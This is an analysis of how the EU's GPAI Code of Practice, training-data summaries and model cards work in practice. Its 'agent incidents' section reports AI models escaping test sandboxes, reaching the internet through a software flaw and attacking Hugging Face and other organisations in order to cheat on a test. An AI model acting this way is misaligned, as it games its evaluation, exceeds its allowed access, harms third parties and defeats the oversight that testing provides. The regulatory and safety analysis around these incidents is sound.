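The Code is specific about procedure but does not set a level of acceptable risk. The provider chooses the risk tiers, defends them and then decides whether its own model is below them. The AI Office does not approve the release. It can challenge the decision afterwards, but it would be arguing against criteria the provider wrote.

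There is a case for leaving fixed risk thresholds out of the Code. In 2025 there was no agreed measure of how dangerous a model was, and a fixed number might have been obsolete within months. The framework must also estimate when the provider will reach its next risk tier, which would give the AI Office some warning. The quality of these frameworks in practice is a separate question, because leading companies had published their own versions before the Code existed.

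The Model Report is much harder to fill with standard phrases than a cookie policy or a GDPR questionnaire. It must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and the results of every relevant test. It also needs at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score.

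Five random samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model tries to break out of its test environment in 2% of runs, the chance that all five samples miss it is about 90%. With 100 samples, the chance falls to about 13%. To address this, the Code requires the provider to add any run that makes a material difference to understanding the risk, and lets the AI Office request a larger random sample. The first measure depends on the provider's judgement, and the second on the AI Office having staff with time to read the runs.

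If the AI Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can also send an interim report and deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before officials see the complete test results.

### Outside testers

The Code's best protection against a self-serving report is probably its requirement for outside testing, which Article 55 doesn't mention. Before release, qualified evaluators with no financial ties to the provider must test the model. After release, the provider must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. The provider generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

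A provider can skip outside evaluation before release if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that meets the Code's conditions for comparison. Another exception applies if the provider searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Heidrich objects that outside testing raises costs and delays launches, and he doubts there are enough independent experts. If he is right about the shortage, companies could often use the second exception. A provider that does so must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but it makes that judgement itself.

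### The Model Documentation Form and who sees what

The Code's other main document is the Model Documentation Form, a template for the technical information that Article 53 requires. This includes the model's size and design, how it may be used, where its training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The form marks which items go to companies that build on the model and which go only to the AI Office or national authorities, if they request them.

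Heidrich notes that the most demanding items, such as exact parameter counts, training times and computing power, are reserved for regulators. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing the forms or looking for copied answers, as they did with privacy notices. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information but does not require publication.

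| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | The items it requests | Nothing, unless the provider volunteers it |
| Safety and Security Framework | The full text, within five business days of approval | A summary, if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model Report | The full text, by the time of release or up to 15 business days later | A summary, on the same condition |
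| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing under the Code |

A company could avoid publishing a summary by arguing that publication isn't needed to reduce a risk, and it can remove anything commercially sensitive from a summary it does publish. Much of what outsiders know about these models therefore comes from the system cards companies publish at release and from the separate public summaries of training data.

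### Giving content to Commitment 8

Commitment 8 requires providers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. In other areas of law, companies have tended to interpret open terms like "appropriate" and "healthy" for themselves.

The Code narrows the first part by describing an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not run research or products. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the system works.

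A company can copy that organisation chart and still leave its chief risk officer as powerless as some of Edelman's diversity officers. The Code tries to prevent this by listing the resources that the people on the chart should have, including staff, money, computing power and access to information, but it does not set amounts.

In October 2026 the European Commission's technology department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. It focuses on the allocation of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification.

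The report interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose. It also applies the EU principle of *effet utile*, which favours the reading that gives a rule a real effect. It compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, then uses the results to set priorities for each measure and produce a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

If a company has a chief risk officer who can't see the results of safety tests, the appointment does little to manage risk. The company might still seem to have done what the Code describes on the wording alone, but reading the commitment by its purpose would give the AI Office grounds to object. The glossary supports this reading because it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

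The report is still a checklist, so it carries the usual risk that companies will tick the boxes and do nothing more. It came out more than fifteen months after the Code, when signatories should already have allocated these responsibilities. Waldman criticised a similar delay under the GDPR. The report cannot bind a court, so a provider that disagrees with it can argue for another reading.

Other questions about the Code may go to the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office and meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The AI Office can use the taskforce to correct misreadings early. The taskforce also brings regulated companies into the discussion of what their duties mean. Campaign groups and rights holders took part in drafting the Code but are not signatories.

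### Who signed and who did not

By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral AI from Europe. Google signed while warning about unintended consequences of the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

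Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". It therefore has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the duties covered by the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. None of them was on the Commission's list in September.

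Companies that have not signed the Code still have to obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have no agreed template for proving that they do. This makes more work per company for the AI Office, which has to assess each one's own method instead of comparing a report with the Code's headings. If one of these companies can show that it manages risks well with fewer documents, that would be evidence that some of the Code's paperwork is unnecessary.

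### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, lists the main enforcement powers by article number.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
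| 101 | Fine the provider |

Fines are capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% cap applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, even if the company's model turns out to be safe. This gives providers some reason to make the Code's reports accurate, because misdescribing their tests when the AI Office asks about them could lead to a fine.

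Yicai reports that the AI Office has also opened three channels for outsiders. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach within the office's jurisdiction. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider for failing to give them proper documentation. People who work with model providers can report violations confidentially, which is close to what the chairs had asked for in 2025. These channels could be important because few of the documents are public. An engineer may know that a Model Report left out a worrying test, which an official who reads only the report would have no reason to suspect.

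Few officials are available to follow up such tips. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI Safety unit and 200 for enforcing the AI Act as a whole. The 36 and the 100 may not count exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large.

The workload may also grow. The chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. They also urged the Commission to recruit faster and pay technical experts more, as the UK's AI Security Institute had done to attract people from the leading companies.

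### The first requests for information

The AI Office titled its requests of 24 August "Simple request for information". The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, thought the title was misleading. In its questions, the AI Office assumed that providers had already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, written their documentation, and either signed the Code or met its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions about Article 55.

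That assumption makes the Code a benchmark for companies that never signed it. The Act lets them comply by other means, but if the AI Office asks how they cover the content of the three chapters, those means will probably closely resemble the Code.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients. It describes one set of questions about the risks of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or published no training-data summary. If that count is right, at least nine of the recipients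 had not signed any part of the Code.

### The agent incidents

Incidents at two companies that had signed the whole Code were the first serious test of the system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models did this to cheat on the test. Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

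The Code lists sandboxes, or isolated test environments, among the measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's control. It also requires a provider to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, but leaves some leeway over what counts as a serious breach. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* listed the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code left unanswered.

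According to Yicai, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents. It did so after judging that the documents the two companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

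The Commission asked for more information in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

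The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing, so any case would face a difficult legal question. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment in internal research, but other lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

The Code is clearer on this point than the Act. Signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. By signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a responsibility that may be broader than the one the Act imposes. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a court applied the exemption strictly, companies would face no direct penalty for failing to manage risks during development, even though the most serious known incidents happened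 at that stage.

### Cooperation and self-declaration

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says that it may use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't sufficient. It held such dialogues throughout the year before August 2026 and planned to intensify them afterwards. Mätzler, who dealt with the AI Office on behalf of providers in that period, found its approach "very cooperative".

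Officials have good reasons to talk with the companies. They need to learn how the newest models work, and most of the people who know work there. An engineer in a technical meeting is more likely to discuss a weak test openly than a lawyer drafting a reply to avoid a fine. Talking can also fix a problem faster than a legal case like Belgium's long dispute with IAB Europe.

Heidrich thinks the system already demands too much, because constant documentation and monitoring will slow development and small European companies will struggle more than American ones with large legal departments. But the chapter on systemic risk applies to few companies and lets smaller ones give less detail. His objection is stronger against the documentation and copyright duties, which cover far more providers.

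Other critics worry that the AI Office relies too heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026 three groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things such as computing power and test results, and to follow the information requests with model evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines where necessary.

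The Code's terms support much of this criticism. Providers set their own risk tiers, do most of the testing and decide which runs are important enough to show. Outside evaluators, random samples and the whistleblower channel allow some independent checking, but only if someone uses them. If the Euronews report is accurate, the AI Office has already found one set of voluntary disclosures inadequate and responded by asking the same companies for more information.

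Article 92 also lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An official with access to a model could rerun a test from the Model Report and compare the scores. An account of how a model escaped during development would be harder to check, because the escape can't simply be repeated. The AI Office would need the company's internal logs or someone who was there.

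## Public summaries of training data

The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, open-source or not, to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Office wrote the form for it. Shortly before the Act came into force, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (June 2024) called training data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

### What the summary is for

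Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", written according to the AI Office's template. Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights under EU law. But it should also be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and respect trade secrets. These aims conflict because a photographer who wants to sue needs to know whether a company copied particular pictures, while the recital calls for a list of the main data collections and a narrative about everything else.

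Copyright holders also need to know when and how a company collected their work. EU law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the copyright holder has opted out. Someone who opted out in 2023 has a stronger complaint about copying in 2024 than about copying in 2022.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists other interests that these summaries can serve. People may want to know whether a company trained on their personal data, and researchers may want to study a model's limitations. Companies that build on a model may want to check how diverse its data is.

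### What the template asks

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply to new models. The first outline drew on more than 430 consultation responses, and 111 stakeholders then commented on it.

| Section | What the provider must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model, types of content, languages, and the amount of data within one of three ranges | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
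| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | Names of datasets that make up 3% or less of the public data of that type |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and the names of other main private datasets if these are publicly known | Names of licensors and of little-known datasets |
| 2.3 Scraped data | Names and behaviour of crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domain names | The other 90% of domains, and individual works |
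| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions, and with which products | How much it used |
| 2.5–2.6 Synthetic and other data | Names of publicly available AI models that generated training data, and a description of other sources | How much it used |
| 3. Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content | Internal practices and trade secrets |

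The ranges in the first section are very broad. For text, a provider chooses between less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. One model in the middle range could be trained on up to 10,000 times as much text as another.

The domain rule in section 2.3 is the most useful part of the form for rights holders. A provider ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, then lists the top 10% in the form "example.com". Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000, while a small company that scraped the same number would list 1,000.

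This rule has a big gap because it covers only data that the provider scraped or had someone else scrape for it. Many providers also use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which they report in section 2.1, where they need to give only the archive's name. A provider that got a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl therefore doesn't have to name the newspaper.

In its form, the Commission asks for "a list" of domains and suggests a downloadable file, but its explanatory notice mentions a "summarised narrative form". The law firm Pinsent Masons read the rule as requiring companies to publish a list of websites. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope.

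The Commission varied the required level of detail by source to protect trade secrets. It asks for little about licensed data, reasoning that the rights holders already know about the deal, but it asks for more about datasets anyone can download. For scraped domains outside the top 10%, it recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a particular site.

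The think tank Open Future had proposed its own version of the form. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank recognised its own categories in the official template but complained that the Commission had replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

### The first search for summaries

The largest providers did not use the form at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their data, much as they had for earlier models. Mistral's technical documentation had included a section on data, but that section also fell far short of the template.

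Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries more systematically. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them.

There were five documents to assess by 12 January 2026. Four were public summaries from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The fifth was a file Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model. It resembled the template but did not mention the AI Act, so Microsoft may not have intended it as a public summary.

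To score the documents, Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 small checks, called metrics. One metric is whether the provider gave its name, and another is whether it gave contact details. An evaluator gives each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 points and multiplies the points by a weight for importance. The metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness score.

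| Transparency score (%) | SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Bielik (SpeakLeash) | Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | Phi-4 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 69 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 87 |
| General information | 74 | 75 | 87 | 70 | 71 |
| Public datasets | 96 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 4 |
| Private datasets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Scraped data | 100 | 100 | 84 | 100 | 0 |
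| User data | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Synthetic and other data | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9 |
| Data processing | 92 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 |
| **Overall transparency** | 83 | 93 | 88 | 87 | 33 |
| **Overall usefulness** | 86 | 97 | 71 | 95 | 25 |

The Swiss summary shows that a provider can complete the form well. Bielik's summary lost points because its list of public datasets sent readers to other documents for the details. Phi-4's file left out whole sections, and its answer to a question about the use of public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

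The high scores are limited evidence of how well providers disclose scraped data. Most of the questions about scraped data did not apply to SmolLM3 or Apertus, and Bria trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little detail. These providers could score 100% without publishing a long list of scraped domains, which is the hardest part of the form for a company that runs its own large crawler.

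A low score also doesn't prove that a provider broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who volunteered more. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, so there weren't two independent assessments. No rights holders took part, although the framework is supposed to measure how useful the summaries are to people like them.

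### What the large providers publish now

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries. Many summaries appeared that summer, shortly before the AI Office could start fining companies on 2 August. OpenAI's files for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 list 29 and 30 July as the dates of their last updates, though an earlier version of the GPT-5.5 summary was online by 9 July.

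The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has continued to search for summaries and had found 39 by 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including some from Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI, ByteDance and DeepSeek. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, 14 of them from Google. The count of missing summaries may be too high, because the Commission lets one summary cover several models if the contents would be identical.

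None of the models the lab has graded from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral or xAI scored above C+ for either transparency or usefulness. Small and open projects got most of the A grades. But the German company Aleph Alpha, which sells its models, got an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI listed its own on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, although the Commission's notice says a summary should accompany the model wherever the provider distributes it.

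OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, a month after enforcement began. In the field for domain names, OpenAI gave only categories of the most relevant domains, including academic and technical repositories, government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also describes kinds of websites and says the data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". The template calls for full domain names, including the part before the dot. The endings alone cover a large part of the web and don't identify any particular site.

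The template asks whether the provider has licensed data from rights holders and offers two boxes, "yes" and "no". Anthropic answered "yes". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and explained that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to private archives.

OpenAI said that it had not trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions with "the AI model", but had used user data from its other products, including ChatGPT. The first answer may be literally correct, since few people can have talked to the model before its release. But a reader who stopped there could conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on people's chats.

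Some answers are more informative. OpenAI disclosed that it used more than a million hours each of audio and video, and that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 produced some of the synthetic data. Anthropic disclosed that part of its data came from physical texts it had acquired. It did not name the models that generated its synthetic data, though the form calls for the names of any that are on the market.

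### A news site looks for its articles

Suppose the owner of a regional news site wants to know whether either company trained on its articles. The two summaries give these answers.

| The owner's question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company scrape my site? | Kinds of website only | Kinds of website, and endings such as .com |
| Could my articles have come from a public dataset? | Common Crawl, version not stated | Common Crawl, version not stated, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
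| When did the company collect scraped data? | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Which crawler can I block? | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Does the crawler obey opt-outs? | It is "designed to respect" them | Yes, "where appropriate" |

The summaries show a website owner how to block the companies' crawlers in future, by naming them in robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, but not whether the companies used articles the site had already published. If the site blocked GPTBot in 2024, for example, the owner can't tell from OpenAI's summary whether the company kept pages it had collected before then. OpenAI also gives a start date for data collection that is more than two years before the company existed, without explaining who collected the earliest data.

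Common Crawl comes out in dated editions, and without knowing which one was used, the site's owner can't check whether it includes the site. Even if the site is there, OpenAI and Anthropic might have filtered out its articles before training.

If a properly completed domain list included the site, the owner would know that the company had scraped it and used some of its content. If the site weren't listed, the company might still have scraped it, since the form omits 90% of domains, or might have taken the articles from Common Crawl. The owner would then have to ask, and neither summary offers a way to do so.

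Illustrators would be worse off, because many show their work on large shared platforms. Even a complete list would confirm only that a company had scraped the platform, not which pictures it took. The Commission left out individual works, reasoning that the Act requires only a summary.

The Hungarian publisher Like Company has already had trouble proving that its work was used to train an AI model. It sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) describes the case as the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar, an adviser to the court, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical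 and advised the court not to admit them. His opinion does not bind the judges.

The case predates the duty to publish summaries, but it shows how useful a list of domains could be to a publisher. It also shows a limit of the template. Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably retrieved the articles to answer users' questions. Providers don't have to disclose that kind of use, because the Act's duty covers only training.

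### California's version

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering twelve categories (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). These include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted or private material.

OpenAI answered that its data comes from public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr points out that the company does not explicitly tell copyright holders whether their work is included. xAI went to court, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing. It has nevertheless published summaries in Europe.

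The European form is more specific and asks for the names of crawlers and scraped domains. OpenAI named its crawlers but not the domains. The added detail led the company to disclose slightly more, but only where the answer was harmless. OpenAI already publishes documentation about its GPTBot crawler, because website owners need the name to block it.

### The providers' case

A company's choice of data helps make its model better than a competitor's, and rivals could copy a detailed list of sources. The Act recognises companies' interest in protecting that choice. Publishing the list could also show attackers which websites to target if they want to plant false or malicious text in future training data. A company that scrapes millions of domains also has to work out how much text, image, audio and video data it took from each.

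The argument about scale is the weakest of these. A company that has kept the web addresses of its data can rank them with software, and the Commission accepts a downloadable file of any length. The Commission also lets providers explain why some information is missing for models released before August 2025.

Secrecy is a better argument, but the Commission considered it when it settled on 10%. A company that thinks 10% is still too much could challenge the rule. The security risk might justify giving the full list only to the AI Office and answering individual questions from website owners, but it can't justify an answer as general as ".com".

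Orr observes that copyright lawsuits have also encouraged developers to be secretive about their data, since any site they name could belong to a future claimant. The worry is understandable, but the recital says summaries should help copyright holders enforce their rights, so some legal exposure is part of the purpose.

### What a list of sources would still hide

Orr doubts that longer lists would make AI companies much more accountable. A list shows what is in a dataset, but not why the company put it there or how anyone could contest the decision. Outsiders don't know how crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research that Orr cites suggests these choices can favour older, well-linked websites from English-language institutions.

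Companies also write this kind of documentation after the fact. In Orr's account, they turn a messy series of decisions into a tidy story, so readers can't see that someone could have decided differently.

This objection is strong if the aim is to understand why a model works poorly in Estonian or repeats a stereotype. The template asks which languages are in the data, but not why the company chose that data. The objection is less convincing for copyright, because the owner of the news site mainly needs to know whether a company copied the articles, and could use a plain list of domains without knowing why the crawler chose them.

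### The template, the answers or the timing

The delay in enforcement best explains the year-long gap in publication, since most of the large providers published little or nothing until the AI Office was about to gain the power to fine them. The template came late, which gave them some excuse at first. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required.

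The published summaries fall short of the law's purpose mainly because of how providers filled them in. OpenAI completed its GPT-6 Astra summary after enforcement had begun and still named no domains, so timing does not explain what companies left out. The template is partly responsible, because it requires little detail about licensed data, lets providers name Common Crawl instead of the millions of websites it covers, and describes the domain list inconsistently. But none of these flaws prevents a provider from naming the sites it scraped most.

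The regulator chose the form of these summaries, which should have limited the drift according to Edelman's theory. The shared form does let outsiders compare summaries line by line and easily spot evasive answers. But large providers have converged on much the same vague wording, which will become the standard in practice if the AI Office accepts it.

Under the Commission's notice, the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and can request corrections. It is still unresolved whether a summary without domain names is good enough, because the August requests that Euractiv reported went partly to companies with no summary at all. The AI Office would need a company's records to check whether a list of domains was accurate, but anyone who opens the summary can see whether it includes one.

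## Model cards and system cards

Leading AI companies usually release a major new model with a long report, often called a system card, that describes what the model can do and how they tested it. These reports grew out of the model card, a short form that a group of researchers proposed in 2018. Legislators have since built on them. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers make its required disclosures in a system card. Because companies began publishing these reports before any law required them, the best guide to their original purpose is what the model card's designers wrote.

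### A short label for a model

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a card of one or two pages with every model they release. Its nine authors, most of whom worked at Google, wanted people to know where a model fails before relying on it, because people often discovered such failures only after someone had been hurt. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and she later helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

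| Section of the card | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it and when, the version, type and licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could change how well it works |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance, and why that way |
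| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it |
| Training data | The same details where possible, otherwise a minimum |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | No set questions |
| Caveats and recommendations | No set questions |

The card was meant for many readers, including engineers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

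The most important recommendation in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" was to break results down by group. Suppose a face detector finds 97% of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 67% of 100 darker-skinned ones. Its overall score of 94% hides that it misses a third of the darker-skinned faces. The paper also called for results for combinations of groups, citing an example from American employment law. In a 1976 case, the court reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs.

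Developers could adapt the cards' sections, choose which groups to test and keep sensitive details private. Mitchell and colleagues hoped the cards would spread because they would help customers compare models.

### What developers filled in

The model-hosting platform Hugging Face adopted the model card and published guidelines for writing one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports an automated analysis of the cards on the platform in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without a card had few downloads.

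| Section | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had trained the model, which they already knew and had little reason to hide. Far fewer described its limits or test results, and the share of cards with those sections was falling. Evaluation sections tended to give scores for the whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues had set out to change.

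The popular cards were longer and more complete, but 89% of their limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production", compared with 12% of limitations sections across all cards. Some disclaimers help readers, particularly those for medical models. Others mainly protect the developer. Similarly, the privacy professionals in Waldman's study came to read "risk" as the risk to their own company.

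Liang and colleagues also found copied text. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 used the exact wording of two automated model-building tools, which add the carbon emissions to the card. The template supplied information that developers rarely provided on their own, since only 97 of the 32,111 cards would have covered the subject without those tools.

To find out whether cards affect how people use models, the team wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. They uploaded the cards in two batches and compared the models' downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that they did not change.

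In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%). Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That isn't very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the second batch's three weeks and should have affected the comparison models too. Downloads also measure popularity, and a card that warned people away from a bad use might reduce them.

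A smaller check suggests that model cards still have gaps, but in different areas. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model gives a particular answer. The sample is too small and its categories too different for a direct comparison with the 2022 figures.

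### From model to system

A chatbot combines a model with instructions, filters and connections to other software, each of which can make the product safer or more dangerous. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine that needs a car around it, and credits Meta with formalising the idea of a system card, which documents the whole product.

Other companies used the same name, or the same idea under another name, for rather different documents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat described these documents in 2025.

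| Company | Document | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards, such as the one for GPT-5 | Capabilities and limits, safety tests before and after release, evaluations by outside groups |
| Anthropic | System cards, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.1 | Tests linked to its safety policy, attempts to make the model misbehave, risks when it operates a computer |
| Meta | 22 system cards | How Facebook and Instagram choose what to show, written for ordinary users, and later some generative AI features |
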